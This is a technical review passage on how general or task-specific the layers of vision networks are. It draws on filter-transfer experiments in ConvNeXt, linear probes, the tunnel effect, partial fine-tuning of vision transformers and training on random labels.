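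A filter is general if its spatial pattern is useful in networks for other tasks, whereas a feature is general if its response to the picture is useful there. Yosinski and colleagues copied the filters and the mixing together, so their 2014 claim was about features, and the ConvNeXt result doesn't contradict it. The title of the 2024 paper, which ends "Deep Filters Are General", is accurate if "filter" means a depthwise filter, but the paper overstates the result by presenting it as evidence against the specialisation that Yosinski and colleagues found.

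ConvNeXt's representation changes a great deal between layers, even though the filters have similar spatial patterns at every depth. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) found that adjacent layers varied widely in how well they could predict each other, and describes the network as moving "back and forth between specialized layers". Since the filters are interchangeable, this suggests that the differences between layers lie mostly in the mixing weights.

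### Transfers between datasets and designs

Babaiee and colleagues then moved depthwise filters between more distant tasks. They trained a smaller network, ConvNeXt-Femto, on each of six datasets: food photographs, sketches, flowers, pets, and the general collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For every pair of datasets, they copied all the depthwise filters from the network trained on one, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on the other for 300 epochs. They also used ImageNet as a source, and this time they included selffer controls.

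The Oxford Pets dataset has 37 breeds of cat and dog, with only 3,680 training pictures. ConvNeXt-Femto had the following accuracy on it.

| Source of the frozen depthwise filters | Accuracy on Pets |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 36.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Femto trained on Pets (selffer) | 52.4% |
| HorNet-Tiny trained on food | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Femto trained on ImageNet | 56.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Femto trained on food | 61.9% |
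| ConvNeXt-Femto trained on sketches | 63.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on ImageNet | 67.0% |

The pet network was 9.5 points more accurate with filters learned from food photographs than with its own. When Babaiee and colleagues copied the food filters block by block, accuracy on Pets rose over about the first eight blocks and then stayed level, whereas AlexNet's accuracy fell as the transfer went deeper.

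HorNet is a different convolutional design, with blocks that don't correspond to ConvNeXt's. To transfer filters between networks of different shapes, Babaiee and colleagues put all the source filters in one stack and filled the new network from the top of the stack. A filter could therefore end up in a different block, on a channel with no connection to its original one. The transfer still helped, which is good evidence that the spatial patterns are reusable. Because filters could be displaced this way, it is also very unlikely that any deep feature was transferred.

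The order of the sources in the table supports the same conclusion. ImageNet contains many images of dogs, but among networks of the same size, its filters helped less on Pets than filters trained on food or sketches. If the depthwise filters carried features for recognising animals, ImageNet should have been the better source. However, the table has only one result for each pair of datasets, so small differences in the order are weak evidence.

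Transfer in the other direction often hurt. Filters from Pets lowered accuracy on food by 9.1 points compared with the food network's own filters. In general, filters from larger datasets worked better, and no pair of datasets lost more than 0.1 points in both directions. Babaiee and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against domain specificity, which should harm transfer both ways. But the Pets filters aren't strictly general either, because they work less well on food than filters learned on food. They seem to be poorly learned, as expected from a network that reached only 36.3% accuracy. The large gains on Pets also reflect both how hard it is to learn good filters from a few thousand pictures and how widely good filters can be used.

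### Freezing the pointwise weights

If the depthwise filters are general, the pointwise weights might contain whatever is specific. To test this, Babaiee and colleagues copied and froze only the pointwise weights and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the source and target datasets were the same.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Selffer, depthwise filters frozen | Selffer, pointwise weights frozen |
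|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 87.6% | 87.3% | 63.6% |
| Sketches | 66.6% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 87.7% |
| STL-10 | 80.4% | 82.7% | 70.5% |
| Pets | 36.3% | 52.4% | 43.6% |
| Flowers | 66.0% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

The task hadn't changed, so these losses can't be due to specificity. Babaiee and colleagues suggest fragile co-adaptation as the cause and note that the depthwise filters these networks learned looked noisier than usual. They don't claim to have shown that pointwise weights are specific.

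The structure of the layer suggests why freezing the pointwise weights does so much more damage than freezing the depthwise filters. Each depthwise filter is tied to one channel. If the frozen pointwise weights were trained with a horizontal-edge filter on channel 17, training has to relearn that filter on channel 17, and an equally good one on channel 40 would not replace it. When the depthwise filters are frozen instead, the pointwise weights can learn to direct a signal to whichever channel has a suitable filter, and there are far more of them to adjust. This would also explain why shuffling the depthwise filters does so little damage.

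The experiment doesn't show how specific the mixing weights are, because freezing them is enough to lower performance by 9 to 24 points on most of the datasets. To test a deep feature, a researcher would have to copy the depthwise and pointwise weights together, along with every layer below, as the ResNet experiment did.

### Reducing the filters to eight

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (depthwise-separable convolutional neural networks), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) then asked how many different depthwise filters a network needs. They collected filters from published networks and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to describe each filter by a single number. They generated fifty candidate filters by decoding evenly spaced values of that number.

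In a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a later version of the same design, they replaced each filter with the closest match of the form $af' + b$, where $f'$ is one of the candidates and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. They then removed candidates one at a time, each time removing the one whose loss did the least harm. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. A second search, which added variations on the best ten, ended with eight filters.

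These eight patterns could replace thousands of learned filters without retraining. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.7% in the Tiny network and from 86.3% to 82.8% in the Huge version, which has 49,632 filters. Eight random filters reduced the accuracy of both networks to about 0.1%, which is chance. This is strong evidence that the learned filters lie close to a few shapes. It doesn't show that a network needs those shapes, because a network trained with one set of filters may fail when they suddenly change, even if it could have learned to use the new ones from the start.

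Babaiee and colleagues next trained networks with the eight patterns frozen in place. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.5% after ordinary training and 82.9% with an extra pretraining stage. HorNet-Tiny reached 81.8% instead of 82.3%. The gains were larger on small datasets. ConvNeXt-Femto reached 66.4% on Pets, compared with 36.3% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, it reached 96.3% instead of 96.9%.

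The number eight slightly understates the variety of these filters, because each filter kept a trainable $b$. Adding $b$ to all 49 weights of a filter gives

$$(f' + b) * x = f' * x + b\,S(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the sum of the channel over a square seven pixels wide. Training could thus add any amount of a broad local average to each pattern.

### What the eight filters compute

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) described the eight patterns with formulas from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of blur. The theory uses Gaussian filters, which blur an image with bell-shaped weights, and their derivatives, which measure how the blurred image changes from place to place. Four patterns resemble differences between neighbouring pixels, and two resemble broader horizontal and vertical derivatives. The other two are a sharpening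 filter and a small Gaussian blur.

Lindeberg and colleagues put their best set of formula-based filters into a trained network and got 65.7% accuracy without retraining. When they froze the same filters and trained the rest of the network, accuracy rose to 82.5%, compared with 82.8% for a network with ordinary learned filters. The formulas are therefore only approximate, but the other weights can adjust to them almost completely. The trained results are averages over three runs that differed very little, so the remaining 0.3-point gap is probably real.

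Lindeberg and colleagues copied the choice of pattern for each channel from a fully trained network and started the other weights from pretrained values, so the network didn't start from formulas alone. Where each pattern goes may not matter much, since Babaiee and colleagues lost little performance when they shuffled filters across blocks.

In that trained network, 4,176 of the 6,624 filters were closest to the small blur and another 915 to the sharpening filter. The blur pattern has a central weight of 0.92, four nearest neighbours of about 0.16, and other weights close to zero. The sharpening pattern has a central weight of 0.98, and none of its other weights exceeds 0.07 in magnitude. About three-quarters of the filters therefore pass their channel on with only a slight change, apart from any local average added through $b$. These filters are bound to be general because a near copy of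 the input can serve any task, but they don't determine what the network detects.

Even fairly simple features depend on mixing. None of the eight filters is tilted, so a diagonal edge detector has to combine horizontal and vertical derivatives:

$$\partial_\varphi = \cos\varphi\,\partial_x + \sin\varphi\,\partial_y,$$

where $\varphi$ is the direction in which the brightness changes. Lindeberg and colleagues caution that this describes the filters as a population only. The formula requires both derivatives of the same channel, whereas the depthwise filters in a real network slide over different ones.

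Guth and Ménard found much the same spatial patterns in networks trained on random labels, so the statistics of natural images are a likely cause, as they are for edge detectors in the first layer.

### Random filters with learned mixing

Yosinski and colleagues compared their copied layers with random ones. The same control for the man-made/natural test on ConvNeXt would be to freeze random depthwise filters and train the rest of the network. Babaiee and colleagues don't report this control. They replaced learned filters in an already trained network with eight random ones, which is a much harsher test.

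The closest evidence comes from other networks. Depthwise-separable networks of the MobileNet family were among the designs that still performed well with random spatial filters in Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet tests. On CIFAR-10, such designs lost less than 2 points of accuracy.

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested both halves of the layer in ConvMixer and in ResNets rebuilt with depthwise-separable layers. On CIFAR and ImageNet, networks that learned only the pointwise weights, with random spatial filters, performed almost as well as fully trained ones, while those that learned only the spatial filters, with random pointwise weights, did far worse. In very wide ResNets, learning only the pointwise weights worked as well as learning everything.

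The random filters had to be varied. Accuracy dropped considerably when Cazenavette and colleagues gave every channel the same nine random filters, and the network failed badly when every filter copied its input. So although most of ConvNeXt's filters nearly copy their input, the minority that compare neighbouring positions are probably essential.

A network that loses only a few points with untrained spatial filters is unlikely to lose many with filters trained on the wrong task. The man-made/natural test on ConvNeXt was therefore unlikely to reveal specificity in the depthwise filters, and the absence of a drop can't be compared with the 25 points that AlexNet lost with whole layers frozen.

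How much ConvNeXt would lose with random filters is uncertain, because its filters are larger than those in most of these networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the disadvantage of random filters grows with filter size. Large learned filters vary mostly near their centre, whereas random ones vary equally everywhere, and mixing random filters doesn't easily produce a sharp central pattern. However, random filters still did well in ConvMixer, whose filters were eight pixels wide. A control on ConvNeXt might well show that learned filters do better, though part of their advantage could come simply from concentrating their weight near the centre.

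### How the two parts change with depth

Guth and Ménard compared spatial patterns and mixing weights separately in VGG-type networks. For the spatial part, they computed the main patterns of variation among each layer's filters. From the second layer up, these patterns were very similar at every depth, and similar across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This agrees with the findings of Babaiee and colleagues, although VGG's layers are ordinary convolutions.

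To study the mixing, Guth and Ménard rebuilt the network with fixed spatial filters in every layer, so it could learn only the pointwise convolutional weights. They aligned the activity of separately trained networks and compared the main directions in their pointwise weights. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar directions over a range of layers, including networks trained on non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet categories. The similarity gradually faded in deeper layers.

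In these networks, the mixing weights depended more on the dataset in deeper layers, while the spatial patterns stayed much the same. We would expect this if the 2014 claim is right about features and Babaiee and colleagues are right about depthwise filters. But the comparison measures convergence, not transferability, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy a transfer would lose at each depth.

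## Which layer serves a new task best: probes and partial fine-tuning

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of cutting and retraining a network by leaving it intact and training only a simple classifier on the activity of each layer. Comparing these classifiers shows which layer serves a new task best.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a single softmax layer trained on the activity of a frozen network. To probe layer $\ell$, a researcher runs the labelled pictures of the new task through the network, records the layer's activity $h_\ell(x)$ for each picture $x$, and trains

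$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell\, h_\ell(x) + b_\ell).$$

Only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ change during training. The probe's accuracy on new pictures gives one point on a curve of accuracy against depth.

Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it can't contain information about the picture that the layer below lacked. Where the probe's accuracy rises with depth, the layers are putting information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A drop in accuracy means that they have either discarded information or put it into a form that a weighted sum can't use, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show which.

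Fragile co-adaptation isn't a problem for probes, because there are no upper layers to relearn. Unlike the 2014 experiment, probing also adds the same thing to every layer, a single weighted sum. But a probe can't use information that needs further processing. Edge detectors are useful for almost any visual task, yet a probe on the first layer does badly because no weighted sum of edge strengths can identify a cat. Low accuracy in the early layers is therefore poor evidence that their features are specific.

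Layers also differ in how many numbers they supply to a probe. Researchers often average each channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel. *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) reports that in VGG16 this gives 64 numbers for each of the first layers and 512 for each of the last convolutional layers, while the two fully connected layers before the output supply 4,096 each. Probe accuracy may rise with depth partly because later layers give the probe more numbers to work with.

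Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also review the early studies, which mostly used a support vector machine, another simple classifier. In 2014, Donahue and colleagues compared the upper layers of AlexNet and got their best results from the first fully connected layer. Sharif Razavian and colleagues found the same in a similar network. *Factors of Transferability* compared layers across 17 tasks, and the best was usually the first or second fully connected layer.

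In AlexNet, the first fully connected layer is layer six, where Yosinski and colleagues found that specificity had become the main cause of lost accuracy. Even so, layer six can still serve a new task better than layer five, because a simple classifier can use its features more easily. Probe accuracy peaks at the layer after which features no longer become easier to use by enough to make up for lost generality, so they may start to specialise well before that layer.

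### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied networks that were very large for their tasks, which all used images 32 pixels wide. They first probed each layer on the network's own training task. Accuracy came close to its final level partway up the network, and the remaining layers added little. They call the lower layers the extractor and the upper layers the tunnel, with the boundary at the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

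| Network | Training data | Layer where the tunnel starts | Share of total depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 36% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 42% |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 (ten categories) | 17 | 50% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 58% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 85% |

Raising the threshold to 98% did not change the VGG-19 boundaries but moved ResNet-34's boundary on CIFAR-10 from layer 20 to layer 29. The boundary is therefore fairly sharp in VGG-19, while ResNet-34's accuracy rises gradually over many layers, so its boundary depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

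Inside the tunnel, the representation becomes simpler. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions along which a layer's activity varies noticeably between pictures. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10, this number fell to about ten, the number of categories. In VGG-19, the representations of pictures in the same category moved closer together, while the centres of the categories moved apart. Papyan and colleagues described a similar effect, neural collapse, in the layer that feeds the classifier, but here it builds up over many layers.

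They then trained probes on ten categories from CIFAR-100, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most cases the best layer was the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy fell along with the number of directions in which a layer's output varied. A layer whose output varies in only about ten directions has little room for distinctions beyond those used to separate the original ten categories, although variation too small to be counted could still carry some information.

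The boundary depended more on the task than on the size of the network. The tunnel began at layer four in fully connected networks of different depths, so extra layers only made it longer. In both VGG-16 and VGG-19, it began at layer seven. Training on more categories moved the boundary deeper. Training on more images did not move it in VGG-19, where the boundary was the same for CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10.

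One of their experiments seems to contradict the idea that late layers are specific. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five, and saved the extractor and tunnel after each stage. Putting the second tunnel on top of the first extractor changed accuracy on the first task only from 92.0% to 92.5%. They concluded that the tunnel compresses representations the same way whatever the task.

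Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* when they repeated the swap with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet categories. With images 224 pixels wide, accuracy on the first task fell from 74.4% to 54.3%, so they concluded that the tunnel does learn something essential to the task.

Neither swap isolates specificity. In the VGG-19 experiment, the second tunnel started from the weights of the first. Tunnel layers also changed much less than extractor layers when Masarczyk and colleagues tracked training on CIFAR-10, so the swap may have replaced the tunnel with a near copy of itself. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the second tunnel had adjusted to the second extractor, so some of the 20-point loss may come from fragile co-adaptation.

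### When the later layers keep helping

The main aim of Harun and colleagues was to find out when the tunnel appears. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, most of them on 100 ImageNet categories, and probed every layer on eight other datasets. If $a_m$ is the accuracy of the best probe on a new dataset and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last layer before the classifier, they compute the percentage that remains:

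$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

If the best layer reaches 80% accuracy and the last layer 60%, $r$ is 75. A tunnel counts as strong when $r$ is below 80 and negligible when it is at least 95. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible.

This measure locates the tunnel from accuracy on the new tasks, whereas the 95% rule uses accuracy on the training task, and the two can give different answers. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32-pixel-wide images, probes on the training task reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on the new datasets began to fall at layer 9. When the same design was trained on 224-pixel-wide images, the fall began at layer 13.

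Several choices in design and training changed the average percentage retained.

| Comparison | Weaker retention | Stronger retention |
|---|---|---|
| Training without, or with, random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| VGG with, or without, early shrinking of the maps (32-pixel pictures) | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| VGG with 17, or 11, layers | 69.4% | 89.2% |

Harun and colleagues also tested the effects of the number of categories and the number of pictures separately. Dividing 10,000 pictures among 10, 50 or 100 categories showed that more categories weakened the tunnel considerably. Adding pictures to a fixed 100 categories had a relatively small effect. A plausible explanation is that a network can separate ten categories while discarding nearly everything else about a picture, but needs finer distinctions to separate a hundred, and some of those distinctions are useful for other tasks.

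They then probed eight widely used networks that others had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training pictures and can fill the whole network. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, found a similar contrast in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Its representation hardly changed over the later layers after training on CIFAR-10, but kept changing through to the last layer after training on ImageNet.

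This is good evidence that the long tunnels in CIFAR networks are not typical of networks trained on large collections. It doesn't show that the top layers of networks trained on large collections are general, because $r$ compares a layer only with other layers of the same network. A network's last layer could be its best for a new task and still be worse than a layer trained on that task, which was the comparison used in the 2014 experiment. The task in all eight new datasets is also to classify whole images, as in ImageNet.

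### Different tasks peak at different depths

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at a much wider range of tasks in *Perception Encoder*. Their largest network is a vision transformer with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, trained to match pictures and videos with captions. They froze it and used each layer in turn as the input for several tasks. For most of these tasks, they trained a read-out more powerful than a linear probe, such as an object detector or a language model.

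Following a point through a video worked best with features from layer 32, detecting objects and estimating distances with those from around layer 40, and answering questions about pictures with those from layer 47. On almost all tasks, performance fell quickly towards the end of the network, although less so on tasks that resembled the original training. Features from the last layer worked very poorly when a language model used them to locate the object that a phrase describes.

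Bolya and colleagues traced the early peak for tracking to a change in how patches exchange information. Up to layer 32, patches draw mostly on their neighbours. From layer 33, a few background patches collect information, and every other patch draws on them. The tracking test can't use this collected information because it matches patches by the similarity of their activity, with no trained read-out, but an object detector can. The gap between layers 32 and 40 is therefore due to the read-out as well as the task.

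They also attached a language model to the vision network at three different layers, and trained the vision network along with the connection so it could adapt to each position.

| Layer attached to the language model | Reading text and charts | Questions about pictures | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 112.8 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 115.7 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 76.5 | 116.7 |

Moving from layer 47 to layer 50 lowered scores on reading text and charts by more than nine points but slightly improved captioning, so no layer was best for every task.

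Further training can also move the best layer. Bolya and colleagues removed the last three layers and trained the rest with a language model on 70 million examples, far fewer than the original training used. Afterwards the last layer was the best in every category of language task they tested, including locating objects from phrases, which the new examples didn't cover. The useful features were probably already in the middle of the network, and the extra training made them available at the output. If so, the decline in the last layers comes from what those layers had to produce during the original training, and general features can survive at any depth.

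A simpler task peaks earlier. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can tell from the activity of a single patch whether it belongs to the main object or the background. The probe computes

$$p(\text{object}) = \sigma(w^\top f + b),$$

where $f$ is the patch's activity and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In 25 vision transformers, the best layer gave between 95.8% and 98.2% accuracy on photographs, compared with 79.8% for guessing from the patch's position alone. Accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked around the middle, and in some networks it then fell.

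The objects and backgrounds were next filled with random textures or plain colours, and the same probes were applied without retraining. Probes on early layers dropped to around chance, while those on the best layers of many networks lost little or nothing. The early-layer probes had evidently relied on surface patterns that tend to go with objects in photographs. A curve based on photographs alone would have suggested that the networks separate objects from backgrounds at earlier layers than they do.

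*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* also notes that a more powerful probe might find information that a linear probe misses, and that the network may not use the information a linear probe finds.

### Where to start adapting a vision transformer

Probes leave the network's features unchanged. In partial fine-tuning, researchers freeze some layers and train the others on the new task. The 2014 experiment restarted the upper layers from random weights, but partial fine-tuning starts from their trained values, so neighbouring layers still match when training begins.

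Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used this method to look for the best layer at which to start adapting. They froze everything below a chosen block and adapted the blocks from there to the top with LoRA, which keeps each trained weight matrix $W$ and adds a small learned correction:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with far fewer weights than $W$, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scale. The experiments covered nine starting depths in six vision transformers, on nine tasks that ranged from finding edges to labelling every pixel with a kind of object. Each result is an average over five seeds.

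In the three sizes of DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels, the best place to start adapting was about a quarter of the way up the network. In AIMv2-L, which was trained to predict the next piece of an image or its caption, the best starting point was about a tenth of the way up. Adapting only the last few blocks worked much worse, and adapting the whole network was often worse than freezing the lowest blocks.

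These depths are much shallower than the peaks in the probe studies, but they measure something else. The best starting point is a compromise between giving the network enough layers to adapt and protecting features that already work, so it doesn't show that features stop being general a quarter of the way up. With only 983 training pictures, adapting too many layers also risked overfitting, and a larger set might favour an earlier start. Mohan and colleagues rescaled each task's results from 0 at the worst depth to 1 at the best before averaging across tasks, so their curves don't show how much accuracy a poor choice would lose.

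They propose that researchers can predict the best starting depth without fine-tuning. They showed each frozen network striped patterns at 36 angles and measured how closely differences in a layer's activity followed differences in angle. They report that this orientation score peaked at or very near the best starting depth in all six networks, and that it predicted that depth better than the other measures they tried. This is hard to reconcile with their results for MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches. Its orientation score was still rising at the last layer, where starting to adapt should work badly.

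A linear read-out of the stripes' angle accounted for more than 95% of the variation in angle at every layer of every network, including layers where the orientation score had fallen. The angle of an edge is one of the most general visual features, and it was still easy to read near the top, even though it was no longer the main thing that determined which patterns produced similar activity. Stripes contain little else to interfere with the read-out, so the angle of one edge in a crowded photograph may be harder to recover.

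### Adapting one block at a time

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took ResNets trained on one set of images and adapted them to a small set that differed in a known way. They fine-tuned a single block, which could be any block including the lowest, and froze the rest. They chose the block that performed best on held-out images and got these results.

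| What changed | Dataset | Best part to adapt | Adapting every layer | Adapting the best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and other damage | CIFAR-10-C | first block | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| New kinds of object within the same categories | Entity-30 | a middle block | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Labels in reverse order | CIFAR-Flip | last layer | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Link between hair colour and gender removed | CelebA | last layer | 82.2% | 86.2% |

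Other datasets showed the same pattern, sometimes with smaller gains. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of fine-tuning only the first block shrank as the number of corrupted images grew, which suggests that freezing the other blocks helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

Lee and colleagues found similar results when they adapted a vision transformer trained on captions to two practical tasks. For medical slides from a new hospital, where lighting differs, adapting only the layer that takes in the patches gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for adapting the whole network. For satellite pictures from other regions and years, where buildings differ in shape and spacing, adapting that layer alone gave 36.0%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network and 44.9% for the last three blocks.

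To check that the best block to adapt indicates where the mismatch lies, they added noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet and then tried adapting each part. Adapting the damaged part always brought accuracy back to about 92%. When the third block was damaged, adapting the first block gave only 27.2%. The method located damage less exactly at the top of the network, where adapting the third block repaired a damaged last layer just as well as adapting the last layer itself.

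A network with two layers shows why the position matters. Suppose it computes $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, where $B$ holds the first layer's weights, $v$ the second layer's, and $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the new pictures are $Ax$, where $A$ is a distortion that an inverse matrix can undo, then changing $B$ to $BA^{-1}$ solves the problem exactly:

$$v^\top \phi(BA^{-1}Ax) = v^\top \phi(Bx).$$

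If the pictures stay the same and the right answers are multiplied by $t$, changing $v$ to $tv$ is enough. Changing only $B$ may not work. For example, if every weight in $v$ is positive, the output can never be negative, so no choice of $B$ can reverse the sign of the answers.

When pictures are distorted by noise or blur, repairing the first layer restores the activity that the upper layer received before, so the upper layer's features still work. The early features are the ones that fail to transfer. The usual order can therefore reverse when tasks differ in picture quality, which suggests that how general the early layers are depends on the tasks as well as the network.

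### Whether there is one location

Relative depth, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, allows a rough comparison between these networks.

| Evidence | What happens there | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Masarczyk and colleagues, fully connected network and VGG-19 | Accuracy on the training task levels off | 0.31–0.42 |
| Masarczyk and colleagues, ResNet-34 | Accuracy on the training task levels off | 0.50–0.85 |
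| Harun and colleagues, 17-layer VGG | Accuracy on new datasets turns downwards | 0.53 (small pictures), 0.76 (large pictures) |
| Harun and colleagues, most networks trained on all of ImageNet | No downturn before the classifier | close to 1 |
| *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* | Probes separate object and background best | about 0.5 |
| Bolya and colleagues | Best layer for tracking, detection and questions | 0.64, 0.80 and 0.94 |
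| Mohan and colleagues, AIMv2-L and DINOv3 | Best place to start adapting | about 0.1 and 0.25 |

The results do not identify a single depth. They differ partly because they measure different things, such as where accuracy starts to fall or which layer works best, but even the same measure gives widely different depths. Depending on the training images, accuracy on new categories can start to fall halfway up the network or not fall at all. In one trained network, the best layer moved from 0.64 to 0.94 of the network's depth when the task and its read-out changed.

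Relative depth isn't always the right scale either. In the fully connected networks of Masarczyk and colleagues, the break stayed at layer four however many layers followed, so its relative depth fell as the network grew. But in most of the vision transformer families that Mohan and colleagues studied, the curves of orientation score against relative depth almost coincided for small and large versions, so the same change took more layers in a deeper network. The training data is a likely reason for the difference. A network can learn to classify tiny pictures into ten categories with only a few layers, leaving the rest as a tunnel, while a network trained on a large and varied collection uses every layer.

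## Changing what the network is trained on

Probes and partial fine-tuning show where features stop being useful in a trained network, but not why the change happens there. To find out why, researchers keep the network's design fixed and alter its source task, for example by scrambling the labels or reducing the training set to one photograph. If a layer still learns equally useful features, it didn't need what they removed.

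### Random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorise. They then trained all its layers on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures, with either real labels or new random ones. With suitable settings, it learned the second set faster than a network that started from random weights. When the second set had real labels, though, its final accuracy on new pictures was lower than that network's.

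*Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018) had already reported accuracy gains of 1–5% from random-label training. But training also makes weights larger, and larger weights can speed up later training regardless of what they encode. Maennel and colleagues controlled for this by scaling the weights back to their original size before the second task, and the network still trained faster.

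They explain part of it by the statistics of the pictures. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of small patches of the training pictures, which records how their pixels vary together, and let $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance matrix of the first-layer filters. Maennel and colleagues proved, for an idealised case in which the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, that training on random labels gives the two matrices the same main patterns of variation $u_i$:

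$$\Sigma_x = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_w = \sum_i \tau_i^2\, u_i u_i^\top.$$

The proof relies on symmetry. The random labels and random starting weights are not biased toward any pattern, so training can pick out only the patterns in the images. Training determines only the strengths $\tau_i$, which are the energy profile that Chowers and Weiss measured. On CIFAR-10 the match was close but not exact, with both real and random labels.

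To test whether these statistics cause the speed-up, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained filters of a network with one convolutional layer with random ones drawn with the same covariance. The new filters gave almost all of the speed-up. They then built filters for a network with three convolutional layers without any training. Working up one layer at a time, they found the main patterns in each layer's input and used them as that layer's filters. They then trained the whole network on real CIFAR-10 labels.

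| Layers with filters built from the pictures | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 56% |

Building all three layers this way worked as well as copying them from a network trained on random labels, which is good evidence that much of what transfers from the lower layers in these small networks comes from the pictures alone. But the advantage had shrunk to three points after 1,000 steps, so a network that starts without it largely catches up.

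Yu and Guth looked for the source of the speed-up in a network with six convolutional layers and a classification layer. After training it to memorise one set of random labels, they reset every weight except those of one type and trained it on another set. Keeping only the classification layer's weights sped up training substantially, but these weights had grown almost 24-fold, and scaling them back removed the benefit entirely. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and scaling them back made almost no difference. Resetting their covariance removed their benefit, and keeping only the covariance preserved some of it.

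The classification layer contributed only the size of its weights, and the useful structure lay somewhere in the convolutional layers. Yu and Guth kept or reset all six convolutional layers together, so the experiment can't show which of them contain it. Matching the statistics of photographs can't fully explain the speed-up, because random coloured pixels have none of those statistics and also gave one.

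### Where memorisation happens

Random-label training can also slow later learning. When Maennel and colleagues changed the scale of VGG16's starting weights and the number of random classes, the pretrained network learned the second task more slowly than a new one. Many units, especially in the later layers, had stopped responding to almost all pictures soon after the switch to the new task. A unit whose output is always zero also stops learning, so the network had fewer working units. In a smaller network, widening the layer before the classifier from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm. Maennel and colleagues call this effect specialisation, but an inactive unit is no use for the old task either, so the slowdown doesn't measure how specific the remaining features are.

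Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, measured usefulness at each depth more directly. They added two layers to the end of a ResNet-18 and trained the network to produce random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures. Then they classified new pictures by the real labels of the 20 training pictures that produced the most similar activity. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

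| Part of the network | Before training | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Second stage | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Third stage | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Fourth stage | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Output of the ResNet | 40.2% | 12.4% |

Memorisation mostly harmed the stages from the fourth upwards. The early stages also became slightly worse, so whatever they gained from the pictures' statistics didn't make their representations of pictures of the same kind more alike. A layer can therefore be a good starting point for further training even if it is no better for classification without that training.

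Anagnostidis and colleagues also randomly altered each picture every time they showed it to the network, by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blending it with another. The training labels were still random, but accuracy on the real labels at the output of the ResNet rose from 12.4% to 76.2%. Training on real labels gave 91.3% with the same alterations and 83.6% without them. Only the two extra layers fitted the random labels, and their accuracy on the real ones was at chance.

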